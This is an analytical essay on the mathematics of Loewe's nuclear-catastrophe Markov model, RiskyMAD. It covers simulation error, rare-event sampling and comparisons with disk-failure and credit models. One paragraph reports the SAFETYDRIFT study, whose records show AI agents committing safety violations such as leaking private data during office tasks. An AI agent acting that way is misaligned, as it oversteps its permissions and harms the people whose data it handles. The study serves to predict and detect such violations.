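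Even permanent lessons from past crises may not prevent eventual catastrophe. Suppose every crisis that ends peacefully halves the crisis rate for good, from 0.1 per year to 0.05, then 0.025 and so on. The rate stays constant and above zero between crises, so another crisis always comes, and each has the same one-in-three chance of being fatal. Catastrophe is still certain, though the median wait rises from 21 years to 33 and the mean becomes infinite.

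The result changes if leaders learn to handle crises better. Suppose that crises keep starting at 0.1 per year, but each peaceful ending halves the chance that the next one escalates, from one third to one sixth, then one twelfth, and so on. The world then has a 47% chance of never suffering a catastrophe, even though neither the crisis rate nor the escalation probability ever reaches zero. The theorem does not apply because the model now needs a new calm state for every crisis survived, and these infinitely many states have no smallest risk m.

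Loewe's examples of learning are the hotline after the Cuban missile crisis and better sharing of intelligence after Able Archer. A hotline mainly helps leaders to end a crisis, so it is the kind of learning that can keep catastrophe from being certain. But governments may not be able to keep making improvements of that size after every crisis. Loewe adds that most people who consider deterrence well managed have careers that depend on it. That is a reason to check their evidence, but it does not affect the mathematics.

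### The case for a rising rate

Loewe considers a constant crisis rate too optimistic. His main reason comes from the theory of failure from which he also takes his one-in-three chance of escalation. According to this theory, when the people in a system believe it is sound, they stop looking for faults, and it steadily gets worse. In his account, governments reduce complicated tensions to "us vs. them", add treaties full of loopholes, and eventually face a crisis that they could have managed in an earlier period. This could happen over the next few decades, but he does not measure any of these trends or estimate how fast the crisis rate would rise.

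His other reason, which is easier to check, is that by his count the number of nuclear-armed states has grown from five to nine since the Cold War. The number of pairs that could come into conflict grows roughly with the square of the number of states, and here it rises from 10 to 36. If the crisis rate had grown in the same proportion, it would now be 0.36 per year, or about one crisis every three years. Yet Loewe names only three crises for the 37 years since 1989, one of them between India and Pakistan. Counting pairs overstates the danger because most of them, such as Britain and France, have no quarrel that could lead to nuclear war.

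Catastrophe can be certain without a rising crisis rate, but a rising rate would shorten the wait. If RiskyMAD's crisis rate grew by 1% a year, the median wait would fall from 21 years to about 19, and with 5% growth, to less than 15. Loewe calls his median an upper bound, which is correct if the rate is rising but wrong if it is falling.

### A way out

The theorem also assumes that no state is permanently safe. Loewe says that catastrophe is certain unless the crisis rate or the escalation rate is exactly zero, but his diagram includes another way to avoid that certainty. An arrow leads from the present risky state to one he calls LifeMAP, in which nuclear powers have replaced mutual threats with cooperation and verified disarmament. He sets the rate of this transition to zero because he sees no such escape under way, which is partly why catastrophe is certain in the base model.

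Let e be the yearly rate at which a calm world reaches permanent safety, and p the chance that catastrophe comes first. The next event for a calm world is a crisis with probability a/(a + e). The crisis is fatal with probability q, and otherwise the world is back where it started. By the same first-step reasoning that gave the mean wait,

p = a/(a + e) × (q + (1 − q)p),

which simplifies to

p = aq/(aq + e).

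The formula does not include the length of a crisis. In RiskyMAD, aq is 1/30 per year. If the exit rate is 0.02 per year, meaning that safety would take 50 years on average if there were no risk of catastrophe first, p is 62.5%. Reducing p to 10% would require an exit rate of 0.3 per year, or an average wait of about three years. With Hellman's hazard of 1% per year instead of RiskyMAD's, an exit rate of 0.02 would give a p of one third.

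The exit has to be permanent. Hellman argued in the 1980s that even eliminating every nuclear weapon would not be enough, because people would still know how to build them and a war would create great pressure to do so. Scouras likewise doubts that abolition would reduce the risk to zero. But a temporary exit can still be valuable. Suppose the world leaves RiskyMAD's risky state at a rate of 0.02 per year and stays safe for a century on average before countries rearm. Catastrophe is still certain eventually, but the mean wait is 90 years instead of 30.

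Loewe acknowledges that moving to a safer system could itself be dangerous, but argues that "any finite transition risk is preferable to infinite-horizon certainty of death". Taken literally, this would justify a plan with a 60% chance of immediate catastrophe. At RiskyMAD's rates, the chance of catastrophe in the next decade is 28%, so the world would do better to spend that decade looking for a less dangerous plan.

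### Certainty at infinity and risk over decades

Engineers find the same certainty in their own models but make little use of it. In the earthquake model of Nardin and colleagues, every building eventually collapses, because collapse is an absorbing state and a strong enough earthquake is certain to occur. They call this long-run distribution "trivial" and say it gives no insight into the building's working life. They instead calculate the chance of collapse within a fixed period, such as 50 years, and the share of the time before collapse that the building spends undamaged.

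A catastrophe that is certain in the long run can be less likely over the next few decades than one that may never happen. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year makes war certain eventually, but the chance of war in the next thirty years is only 3%. If the hazard instead starts at 2% and falls by 5% of its value each year, there is a 67% chance that war never happens, but a 27% chance that it happens within thirty years. The cumulative chance of war stays lower under the constant hazard for about 400 years.

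Adding a small permanent risk to the falling hazard has a similarly misleading effect. An extra risk of one in 10,000 a year raises the chance that war ever happens from 33% to 100%. But it raises the chance of war within a century by less than one percentage point, and the chance takes almost 2,900 years to reach 50%. A hazard that falls in inverse proportion to time is an even more extreme case. If it starts at 2%, war is eventually certain, but the chance of it does not reach 50% for hundreds of trillions of years, far longer than the age of the universe.

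Loewe regards it as a strength that his conclusion is the same whether the median wait is four days or three centuries. For a policymaker this is a weakness, because a conclusion that holds for every positive hazard can't be used to choose between policies. Halving the hazard doubles the mean wait, but catastrophe is still certain eventually. The longer wait matters, just as the roulette player in Hellman's essay would be right to prefer the revolver with 600 chambers because he could expect to survive more rounds.

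Long horizons also make mistakes hard to notice. In The Strategist, Nye gives the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war over 40 years becoming 99% after 8,000 years. The correct figure is 87%, and reaching 99% would take about 18,000 years. Nye's more important point is that almost everything about the risk may change over such a period, and people may have more pressing concerns than nuclear war.

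In his later chapter, Hellman bases his argument on the size of the yearly risk, not on eventual certainty. He says that a failure rate for deterrence of one in 100 million a year would be acceptable because it is comparable to the chance of an asteroid strike that could cause human extinction. If that rate stayed constant, nuclear war would still be certain, after an average of 100 million years. He objects to a rate of 1% a year because a child born today would probably live to see a nuclear war. McNamara's warning is a reasonable summary of that danger, even if nothing proves that the danger will last indefinitely.

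### Hellman's defence of constant rates

Hellman assumes constant rates, despite the great variation in the past, because nobody can say when the next peak of danger will come. This is a good defence against the objection that danger comes in bursts, since danger can still vary in a chain with constant rates. In RiskyMAD, the hazard of catastrophe is zero in calm and 3 per year during a crisis, and crises begin at random. The model requires only that a crisis is equally likely to start in every calm year, which is close to what Hellman means.

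This defence is weaker against a trend, because a forecaster who can't date the next crisis may still have evidence that crises are becoming more or less common. Gross, for example, doubled his estimate partly because arms-control treaties had disappeared. Others might expect a fall because governments communicate better. A forecaster with evidence of either kind should build it into the rates. Scouras warns that the direction is often unclear, since smaller arsenals would make a nuclear war less destructive but might also make one more likely.

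Over a few decades, a slow trend in the hazard matters less than uncertainty about its present rate. At Hellman's rate of 1% a year, a child has a 57% chance of seeing a nuclear war in their lifetime. That chance becomes 44% if the hazard falls by 1% a year, and 74% if it rises by 1% a year. Both figures are well within the range of 25% to 92% that Hellman gets from uncertainty about today's rate.

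## What simulation runs can and cannot show

RiskyMAD is simple enough to solve exactly, but Loewe estimated its waiting times by simulation. For each of three crisis rates, he simulated forty random histories and recorded how long each lasted before catastrophe. He reports as his central result that about one history in forty ended within the first year at every crisis rate. At his published rates, the exact chance of catastrophe in the first year is more than nine times as high in his most pessimistic scenario as in his most optimistic one, but forty runs per scenario were too few to show the difference.

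### Generating a history

Statisticians call this use of random numbers the Monte Carlo method, and each history a run. Loewe's runs follow an algorithm from chemistry. Gillespie (1977), in *Exact Stochastic Simulation of Coupled Chemical Reactions*, wanted to track the number of molecules of each kind in a gas as chance collisions set off reactions. He saw that a simulation needs to answer only two questions at each step: when the next reaction will occur, and which reaction it will be. For a chain like RiskyMAD, his recipe is:

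1. Add up the rates of all jumps out of the present state. Call the total R.
2. Draw two random numbers, r₁ and r₂, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Wait for a time (1/R) × ln(1/r₁).
4. Go through the possible jumps in order, adding up their rates, and stop as soon as the sum exceeds r₂ × R. Make the jump whose rate came last.
5. Move the clock forward by the wait, and start again from the new state. Stop at catastrophe.

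The third step gives the right distribution because the wait exceeds t only if r₁ is below e^(−Rt), and the chance of that is e^(−Rt), the survival function of an exponential wait at rate R. The fourth step gives each jump a probability proportional to its rate.

A single history is easy to generate by hand. In RiskyMAD's base scenario, the only way out of calm is a crisis, at a rate of 0.1 per year, so r₂ is not needed for that step. During a crisis, R is 9 (6 for de-escalation plus 3 for escalation), so the world returns to calm if r₂ is below two thirds.

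| State | r₁ | Wait | r₂ | Next state | Clock (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.42 | 8.68 years | – | Crisis | 8.68 |
| Crisis | 0.31 | 48 days | 0.58 | Calm | 8.81 |
| Calm | 0.17 | 17.72 years | – | Crisis | 26.52 |
| Crisis | 0.83 | 8 days | 0.91 | Catastrophe | 26.55 |

In this run, the world survives the first crisis but reaches catastrophe in the second, after 26.55 years. Different random numbers would give a different history. For example, if the last r₂ had been 0.61 instead of 0.91, the world would have returned to calm and the run would have continued.

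Gillespie calls the method exact because he derived it rigorously from the assumed chances of each reaction, so it captures all the random variation they imply. Earlier methods were approximations. In 1972 Nakanishi divided time into small steps and decided at each one which reaction, if any, took place. With one-day steps, an average history of RiskyMAD would take 11,000 steps and still be approximate, while Gillespie's method needs about six jumps. A 1974 scheme by Bunker and colleagues chose the next reaction at random but replaced the random wait with its average. Applied to RiskyMAD, this would make every calm period last exactly ten years. The mean wait for a catastrophe would still be 30.3 years, but no catastrophe could happen in the first ten years.

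Gillespie's method is "exact" in the sense that it generates each history with the probability the model gives it, but it can't make the model's rates more accurate.

### Forty runs for each crisis rate

The table compares Loewe's results with the exact values. All times are in years.

| | Pessimistic (0.3 crises a year) | Base (0.1) | Optimistic (0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 40 runs | 6.4 | 19 | 51 |
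| Exact median | 7.2 | 21.1 | 69.6 |
| Mean of 40 runs | 10 | 33 | 96 |
| Exact mean | 10.3 | 30.3 | 100.3 |
| Shortest run | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Longest run | 36 | 127 | 329 |

The simulated medians and means agree with the exact values about as well as one could expect from forty runs. For an exponential wait, the standard error of the mean of N runs is the true mean divided by √N, or 16% of the true mean for forty runs. The median has almost the same standard error in years, which is about five years in the base scenario. There, 95% of sets of forty runs would have a median between about 13 and 32 years. The optimistic scenario's median of 51 years is the furthest from its exact value, but about one in ten sets of forty runs would give a median that low or lower.

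An error of five years matters more for a median of 21 than for a mean of 30. Since the wait is nearly exponential, Loewe could have estimated the medians more precisely by multiplying his means by 0.693. That gives 7, 23 and 67 years, and 67 is much closer to the exact value than his estimate of 51.

The runs within a scenario differ enormously, as nearly exponential waiting times always do. In the base scenario, 90% of histories should last between 1.7 and 91 years, and the longest of forty should last about 129 years on average. The overview of an early poster from Loewe's own project, Balospe's *Avert Nuclear Armageddon with Global 2 Cent/Day Donations* (2025), calls this variability the poster's "most alarming finding", but it comes from the model, and more runs would not narrow it. They would only reduce the error in estimates such as the mean.

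Loewe's published code stops each run after 200 years, yet he reports a run of 329 years in the optimistic scenario, so the code can't have produced all of his published results without at least a longer limit. He presumably raised the limit for that scenario, which was sensible because about 14% of runs at that crisis rate should last more than 200 years. Recording all of them as 200 years would lower the expected mean from 100 years to 87 but would not change the median.

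### One run in forty

A run either ends within the first year or does not, so the number that do has a binomial distribution. If each run has a probability p of ending in time, the chance that exactly k out of N runs do so is

N!/(k!(N − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k).

The next table applies this to Loewe's three scenarios.

| Crises per year | Exact chance within 1 year | Expected number in 40 runs | Chance of none | Chance of exactly one | Chance of two or more |
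|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.3% | 3.3 | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 2.9% | 1.2 | 31% | 37% | 32% |
| 0.03 | 0.9% | 0.4 | 70% | 25% | 5% |

With forty runs, the estimated probability of a catastrophe in the first year can only be a multiple of 2.5%. The correct probability in the optimistic scenario is 0.9%. Usually none of the forty runs will have a catastrophe in the first year, so the estimate will be 0%. If one run does, the estimate will be 2.5%, which is almost three times too high.

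A confidence interval makes the imprecision explicit. The method is the same as for counts of crises, with the binomial chance of one or more early catastrophes for the lower limit and of one or fewer for the upper limit:

1 − (1 − p)^40 = 0.025, which gives p = 0.06%

(1 − p)^40 + 40p(1 − p)^39 = 0.025, which gives p = 13%.

One success in forty is compatible with any chance from 0.06% to 13%. All three exact values fall in this range, so getting the same count in each scenario is no reason to think the chances are the same.

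The probability of exactly one early catastrophe in each of the three scenarios is only about 1%. But Loewe writes that "approximately" one run in forty ended within the year, which leaves open whether the pessimistic scenario had one such run or three. The overview of a later poster, Balospe's *How to Avert Accidental Nuclear Winter and Why It’s Urgent* (2025), has "at least 1 in 40" instead. The shortest run in each scenario lasted less than a year, which confirms that wording. The probability of at least one early catastrophe in every scenario is 20%, so this result is unremarkable, and it doesn't imply that the first-year risk is the same at every crisis rate.

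Loewe was warned about this in April, when he had the AI model Claude review a draft in the roles of ten critics. The review was published as Balospe's *Adversarial Review* (2026). The "hostile statistician" found forty runs "marginal" for the claim, recommended 400 or more, and pointed out that one can calculate the first-year chance exactly from the model. Ten early catastrophes in 400 runs would give the same rate of one in forty, but the interval would be about 1.2% to 4.5%. That excludes both 8.3% and 0.9%, so 400 runs in each scenario would very probably have shown that the claim was false.

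Loewe revised the paper but kept the forty runs. He added the shortcut a × q instead of the exact chance, and only for the base scenario, where it gives 3.3%. The same formula gives 9.5% for the pessimistic scenario and 1.0% for the optimistic one. He also added the table of escalation probabilities, in which the first-year chance ranges from 1.0% to 4.9%, but in the abstract of the May version he still calls one in forty "robust" across those probabilities.

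*Nuclear Roulette Is Unwinnable*, an introduction by Balospe for general readers, makes the claim most prominently. It compares the world to someone who must fire a revolver once a year with one of its forty chambers loaded, and says the odds are the same whether the crisis rate is high, medium or low. The exact figures for the first year correspond to a revolver with about 12 chambers in the pessimistic scenario, 34 in the base scenario and 113 in the optimistic one.

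### A run that ended in four days

The shortest run in the pessimistic scenario lasted 0.01 years, or about four days. For a history to end that quickly, a crisis must begin almost at once and then escalate almost at once. For very short times t, the chance of both is approximately

a × c × t²/2,

where a is the crisis rate and c the escalation rate. With a at 0.3, c at 3 and t at 0.01, this is 0.0045%, or about one history in 22,000. The chance that at least one of forty runs is so short is about 0.2%. If Loewe rounded the figure down from just under 0.015 years, the chance is 0.4%. The shortest of forty runs at these rates would typically last about 100 days.

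There are several possible explanations:

- **Luck.** An event with a chance of 0.2% to 0.4% does sometimes happen, and a reader who looks through a table for odd values has more than one opportunity to find one.
- **Different rates.** Both poster overviews describe a crisis as a coin toss, and the revision note of an April draft by Loewe records a correction of the escalation probability from 0.5 to one third. The runs might date from before the correction. The means count against this, because a coin toss would give expected means of 7, 20 and 67 years, and Loewe's are 43% to 62% higher. The crises in the runs might also have been shorter than the published rates imply. But even if every crisis ended instantly, the chance of so short a run would only be 4% to 6%.
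- **A different starting point.** If the run began during a crisis, an end within four days would be unsurprising. If all forty runs had begun that way, though, about a third of them would have ended within months.
- **A mistake in recording.** A shortest run of 0.1 years would have had a chance of 13%, so a misplaced decimal point would explain the figure. The summary figures did change between drafts. The pessimistic mean went from 12 years to 10 and the optimistic mean from 90 to 96, with no mention of new runs.
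- **A fault in the software.** The developers describe repeated tests of the simulator in *Prototype Evolvix* (2015), but most of those tests are undocumented. Gillespie cautions that it is hard to say what makes a random number generator reliable.

The published figures are not enough to decide between these explanations, but someone with the forty individual waiting times could probably rule out several of them in a few minutes.

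Loewe uses this run as the lower end of his range, from four days to three centuries. The shortest and longest runs are a poor summary of any simulation because they move further apart as the number of runs grows. With a million runs of the same model at the pessimistic rates, the shortest would typically last about eleven hours. The 5th and 95th percentiles avoid this problem because they converge as more runs are added.

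### How many runs are enough

The number of runs required follows from the binomial distribution. Score each run 1 if catastrophe comes within the period and 0 if it does not. The score has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the average of N scores has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). For a rare event, the error matters in proportion to p itself, as *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) explains. An error of one percentage point is minor if the true chance is 50% but makes the estimate useless if the true chance is 0.1%. Dividing the standard error by p gives the relative standard error,

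r = √((1 − p)/(pN)),

and solving for N gives

N = (1 − p)/(p × r²).

| Chance to estimate | Relative standard error with 40 runs | Runs needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 52% | 1,100 |
| 2.9% | 91% | 3,300 |
| 0.9% | 168% | 11,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,580% | 1,000,000 |

*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) notes that, for small p, the number of runs needed for a given relative error is roughly proportional to 1/p. The error depends on the number of catastrophes among the runs. About a hundred catastrophes give a relative error of 10%, the same as for a count of crises. Estimating the mean wait takes far fewer runs, because every run contributes to it. A hundred runs give the same precision for the mean, and the median needs about 210. Forty runs were therefore nearly enough for Loewe's means but far too few for his headline result.

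Simulation can also check a formula, if there are enough runs. Loewe's one in forty is consistent with the 3.3% from the shortcut, as he says, but forty runs would also have been consistent with a formula wrong by a factor of four. He would have needed about 8,000 runs to show that the shortcut overstates the exact chance of 2.9%, enough to make the gap twice the standard error.

None of this would have been expensive. An ordinary computer can generate a million histories of RiskyMAD in seconds.

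### When catastrophe is too rare to simulate

For large models and very small probabilities, a million runs may take too long. *Importance sampling of unbounded random stopping times* (2026) reports that engineers, climate scientists and financial analysts all face this problem. According to *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025), a precise interval requires "infeasibly many" plain runs. Two families of methods reduce the number of runs needed.

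Importance sampling makes the rare event common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a crisis has a chance of one in 1,000 in a given year and escalates with probability one in ten, so the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000. A modeller can instead simulate a world in which both probabilities are one half. A quarter of the runs then end in catastrophe. Each of these counts as the ratio of its true probability to its simulated one,

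(0.001/0.5) × (0.1/0.5) = 0.0004,

instead of 1. The average over all runs is 0.25 × 0.0004, or one in 10,000, which is correct. About 300 runs now give a relative error of 10%, where plain simulation needs a million.

The gain depends on choosing the altered probabilities well. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) warns that it isn't hard to find cases where importance sampling does much worse than plain simulation. This can happen when the altered model makes a second route to catastrophe less likely. The few runs that take that route then carry so much weight that one more or one fewer greatly changes the estimate.

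Splitting keeps the model's probabilities unchanged and spends more of the computation on histories that have already moved towards the rare event. It suits events that happen in stages, each more likely than the whole event. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) illustrates it with the example of flipping a coin and hoping for three heads. When a sequence starts well, the computer makes copies of it that continue independently, and counts each success among the copies as one seventh. In the nuclear example, the computer could make a hundred copies of every history that reaches a crisis and count each catastrophe as one hundredth. That would need about 109,000 initial histories instead of a million. The reduction is smaller than with importance sampling because only one initial history in a thousand reaches a crisis, and copying doesn't raise that fraction.

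RiskyMAD can be solved exactly in a few lines, so it needs neither method, nor any simulation. Loewe could have got the exact solution from his own software, the Evolvix compiler, which has a switch for solving a model as a set of ordinary differential equations instead of simulating it. For most models the equations are only an approximation. Gillespie points out that they give exact averages only for very simple linear systems, but RiskyMAD is one of these, and its equations are the ones that govern the probabilities of calm and crisis. If the world starts as one unit of calm, the amount of "Dead" at time t is exactly the probability that catastrophe has happened by then, which is 0.029 after one year.

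Simulation becomes worthwhile when a model has too many states to list or too much memory to be a simple chain. Nuclear incidents tend to cluster, so a modeller might use a Hawkes process, in which each crisis makes further crises more likely for a while. *Compound Multivariate Hawkes Processes* (Karim, Laeven and Mandjes, 2023) studies several such processes that also trigger events in one another, as when one cyberattack leads to others. In its example, an insurer is ruined if too many claims arrive. If the influence of past events fades exponentially, the process is still Markovian and many quantities have explicit formulas. Otherwise, analysis usually gives only the rough rate at which the probability of ruin shrinks as the insurer's reserves grow. Karim and colleagues therefore developed a form of importance sampling to estimate the probability itself. A nuclear model with clustering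 might need the same method, though a few dozen incidents would hardly be enough to estimate how quickly the influence of each one fades.

### Simulating histories and sampling rates

Analysts use Monte Carlo methods for two purposes that are easy to confuse. Loewe fixes the rates and simulates many random histories. This shows how much outcomes would vary by chance if the rates were known. Barrett and colleagues, in their fault tree for mistaken nuclear war, draw the rates and probabilities themselves at random from wide ranges to show how much uncertainty about them affects the result.

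To sample yearly hazards for RiskyMAD, one draws a crisis rate from the gamma distribution suggested by four crises in forty years, draws an escalation probability from its distribution given that all four ended peacefully, and multiplies the two. Repeating this many times gives hazards that average 1.7% a year, with 90% of them between about 0.08% and 5.2%. A formula then gives the chance of catastrophe over any period from each hazard, so there is no need to simulate histories.

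The sampling error of a large simulation at fixed rates is small compared with this range. A million histories of the base scenario would give a first-year chance of 2.90%, plus or minus 0.03 percentage points. That precision applies only to a world with exactly 0.1 crises per year of calm and a one-in-three chance of escalation, and nobody knows whether the real world is like that. Once sampling error is small compared with the uncertainty about the rates, further runs are a waste of time. A few thousand runs are enough for RiskyMAD.

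According to the description of the Evolvix compiler, models of this sort require "extensive parameter sensitivity analyses" before they are fit to publish, and modellers can describe an uncertain quantity with a distribution to sample from. The prototype has no built-in way to repeat a simulation over many sets of parameters, so Loewe's laboratory wrote separate scripts to do this for an earlier study. For RiskyMAD, Loewe varied the rates one at a time.

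A modeller can also mix the two procedures without noticing. Loewe's paper keeps the three scenarios apart, but his 2025 poster has a panel that pools all 120 runs. Pooling equal numbers of runs amounts to treating the three crisis rates as equally likely. On that assumption, the chance of catastrophe within a year is 4.0%. If Loewe had run the pessimistic scenario eighty times instead of forty, the pooled first-year chance would have been expected to rise to 5.1%, even with no new evidence about nuclear weapons. Anyone who pools runs should therefore choose each scenario's weight deliberately and justify it.

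Running a simulation more times will not show that the model's structure is wrong, whether its rates are fixed or sampled. If a false alarm in peacetime can start a war directly, or if each crisis changes the odds of the next, every run of RiskyMAD will leave that out. A modeller can build such a feature into a second model and compare the results, often most easily by simulation. This shows how much the feature would matter, but historians still have to establish whether it exists in the real world.

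Gillespie's algorithm assumes that each possible reaction has a fixed chance per unit of time as long as the state of the gas does not change. He derived this from the physics of a well-mixed gas in thermal equilibrium, where molecules are spread evenly and collide at random. No comparable argument exists for governments in a crisis, so Loewe had to assume fixed chances without deriving them.

Loewe describes the one-in-forty figure as "observed" in the simulations and "confirmed" by the shortcut calculation. Both calculations start from the same crisis rate and escalation probability, so their agreement is only a loose check on the arithmetic. He compares the figure with air travel, where about one flight in ten million ends in a crash. That rate comes from counting real flights, so every safe landing adds a little evidence. More runs of RiskyMAD would not add to the evidence about nuclear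 war, which consists of a few real crises, none of which led to nuclear war.

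## How such models have fared where outcomes can be counted

Nobody can compare RiskyMAD's forecasts with a record of nuclear wars, but hard disks, companies and nuclear reactors have failed often enough for analysts to compare the failures with forecasts from similar mathematics. Many of those forecasts were wrong, apparently by a factor of hundreds for reactors, and most of the errors came from assumptions that RiskyMAD also makes.

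### The mean time to data loss

Data centres protect files by storing them redundantly across an array of disks. The simplest arrays lose data only if a second disk fails before the operator has replaced the first and rebuilt its contents. *Mean time to meaningless* (Greenan, Plank and Wylie, 2010) describes the standard model of such an array, a Markov chain with three states: all disks working, one disk failed, and data loss.

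This is RiskyMAD under other names. Suppose that there are n disks, each failing at rate λ, and that repairs finish at rate μ. The crisis rate a is nλ, because any disk can fail first. The de-escalation rate b is μ, and the escalation rate c is (n − 1)λ, because any of the remaining disks can fail second. The formula for the mean wait then gives the mean time to data loss:

(μ + (2n − 1)λ)/(n(n − 1)λ²) ≈ μ/(n(n − 1)λ²).

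If eight disks each fail at a rate of 0.88% a year and repairs last a day on average, some disk fails about every 14 years. In one such failure in 5,900, a second disk fails before the repair is finished and data is lost, so the mean time to data loss is about 84,000 years. The mean depends on the failure rate of both the first disk and the second, so if the true rate is 3.4 times as high, the mean falls by a factor of nearly twelve, to 7,200 years.

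Greenan and colleagues object that numbers like these are of little use for judging a real array, which may be in use for ten years. One archive system came with an estimated mean of 1,400 years. That would imply a 0.7% chance of loss in the first decade only if the hazard were constant, and an array's hazard is not. Even if the Markov model is right, the mean can mislead over short periods. Amer and co-authors solved the chains for five kinds of array exactly and found that estimates based on the mean were generally good for the long term but greatly understated the arrays' short-term reliability. The shortcut a × q has the same fault in RiskyMAD.

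Because the model has no memory, it can make data loss look either too unlikely or too likely. When a repair ends, the model treats every disk as new, although only the replacement is. This hides wear and makes data loss look too unlikely in an old array. In arrays that can survive several failures, the model also discards the progress of earlier repairs whenever another disk fails. If the first disk is 90% rebuilt at that point, a faulty sector elsewhere can destroy only data from the last 10%, but the model counts a fault anywhere as a loss, which makes data loss look too likely. According to *Reliability Models for Highly Fault-tolerant Storage Systems* (2013), an older formula was inaccurate for such arrays probably because it ignored rebuilding progress.

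Comparisons with more detailed simulations also differ on whether the simpler models make the time to data loss too long or too short. Greenan and colleagues report a mean of 37.6 years from the Markov model for an array of eight disks, which implies about 266 losses per thousand arrays over ten years. Their simulation, with more realistic times for failure and repair, produced 183 double failures. *Significance of Disk Failure Prediction in Datacenters* (2017) reports a mean of about 440,000 years from a theoretical model of a 27-disk array. That is 3.5 times the mean from a simulation in which disks wore out with age, though no operator will ever be able to check either figure.

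Greenan and colleagues propose replacing the mean time to data loss with the expected amount of data lost, per terabyte of capacity, within a stated period. Unlike the mean time, this measure distinguishes losing a single block from losing everything. The nuclear equivalent would be the expected number of deaths over, say, thirty years.

### Real disks

Manufacturers usually state a disk's reliability as a mean time to failure of 1 to 1.5 million hours. They get such figures by extrapolating from short stress tests or from earlier products. A million hours is 114 years, far longer than any disk stays in use, and corresponds to a failure rate of 0.88% a year.

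*Disk failures in the real world* (Schroeder and Gibson, 2007) compared advertised failure rates with replacement records for about 100,000 disks. Customers replaced an average of 3.01% of their disks a year, and 13.5% in the worst group of disks under five years old. Some of the replaced disks may have been sound, since one manufacturer found no fault in 43% of returned disks. Reducing the average by 43% still leaves 1.7% a year, about twice the highest advertised rate.

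The replacement rate also rose with age. In one cluster of computers it nearly doubled from the first year to the second and again by the third, though engineers had expected it to stay level for several years. In the fourth and fifth years it was seven to ten times the advertised rate.

Failures in that cluster came in bunches. If they had been independent and occurred at a constant rate, the chance of twenty or more replacements in a month would have been less than 0.24%. Nearly 20% of months had that many, and another 20% had one or none. Two disks failed within the same hour four times as often as an exponential distribution predicts. The mean time to data loss depends on how often disks fail close together, so a model that assumed independent failures at a constant rate would have underestimated the risk of data loss even if its average failure rate was right.

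The expected wait for the next replacement also grew with the time since the last one. It was about four days just after a replacement, but fifteen days after twenty days without one. In a memoryless process it would have stayed at four. A forecaster who is unsure of the value of a constant hazard also expects a longer wait after a quiet period, but here the hazard itself varied. Schroeder and Gibson found the same pattern within a single year, so ageing alone does not explain it.

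Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, analysed 504,624 disks belonging to Backblaze, a storage company. The disks had 31,881 failures in about two million disk-years, or 1.6% a year. A lifetime curve that researchers often use in storage simulations, including some of Amer and Long's own, predicted 2.4 times as many failures as occurred.

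For each of nine successive years, Amer and Long fitted their models to the data from earlier years and forecast that year's disk failures. The forecasts used the actual number of disks in service, so they tested only the failure rates. One model that allowed for age and for differences between products was still far off in some years. In 2020 the fleet had 44% of the failures the model predicted, and in 2023 it had 144%. For 169 combinations of product and year with plenty of data, ranges meant to contain the outcome 95% of the time contained it only 44% of the time. When Amer and Long allowed for good and bad years that affect many disks at once, this rose to 92%.

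Years in which many disks fail raise an array's risk of data loss by more than their effect on the average failure rate suggests. Suppose that every disk fails at a rate of 1% a year in good years and 5% in bad ones, and that good and bad years are equally common, so the average is 3%. An array that survives one failure loses data at a rate roughly proportional to the square of the disk failure rate, and the average of the squares, 13, is 44% higher than the square of the average, 9. If the array survives two failures, the rate of loss is roughly proportional to the cube, and is 2.3 times as high as the average failure rate implies.

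In Amer and Long's simulations of three products, data loss became 11 to 15 times as likely when the disks in an array shared good and bad years, even though each disk's failure rate hardly changed. Under another assumption about the size of the shared variation, it became 51 to 93 times as likely. Amer and Long had no record of real array losses to check either range against.

Even this large record is little help in predicting the distant future, because only 2% of the operating time came from disks more than eight years old. Models with similar three-year forecasts differed by up to 18 percentage points on a disk's chance of surviving fifteen years.

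### Credit ratings and memory

Banks need to know how likely companies are to default on their debts, including those with the highest credit rating, which hardly ever default within a year. Jarrow, Lando and Turnbull (1997) modelled a company's rating as a Markov chain with default as the absorbing state. Such a chain can give a top-rated company a positive chance of default even if no company has ever gone directly from the top rating to default, because the company can be downgraded first and default later.

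Suppose, for illustration, that top-rated companies move to the next rating at 8% a year, and that companies with that rating default at 0.2% a year. Ignoring other moves, the chance that a top-rated company does both within a year is about 0.08 × 0.002/2, or one in 12,500. An analyst who followed a hundred top-rated companies for twenty years would have an 85% chance of seeing no such default. In that case, counting defaults would give an estimate of zero, while the chain would give a small positive estimate based on steps that do occur. A chain of crises estimates the risk of nuclear war in the same way, but nobody has observed its last step.

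The estimate depends on the Markov assumption that a company's path to its current rating doesn't matter. Lando and Skødeberg (2002), who used the exact dates of rating changes, found that a recent downgrade makes another one more likely. Two companies with the same rating can therefore face different risks. A chain that uses one average rate for both understates the risk for a company that has just been downgraded and overstates it for one that has held its rating for years. In the example above, if companies defaulted at five times the usual rate in the year after a downgrade, the chance of default for a top-rated company would be five times as high, or one in 2,500.

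A Markov chain can still be useful when its no-memory assumption is false. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) fitted an absorbing chain to 285 records of AI agents doing office and technical tasks, where the absorbing state was a safety violation such as leaking private data. On 72 held-out records, the chain predicted 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms in 11.8% of safe cases. A test in the paper rejected the no-memory assumption, but adding one step of memory changed neither figure.

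### Reactor accidents and the record

A reactor's core-damage frequency is the yearly rate of accidents that damage its fuel. Engineers estimate it by probabilistic risk assessment, the method Hellman wanted to apply to deterrence. They multiply the rate of initiating events, such as floods and power failures, by the share that get past the safety systems. This is the same a × q calculation, but the record of reactor accidents is long enough to test the result.

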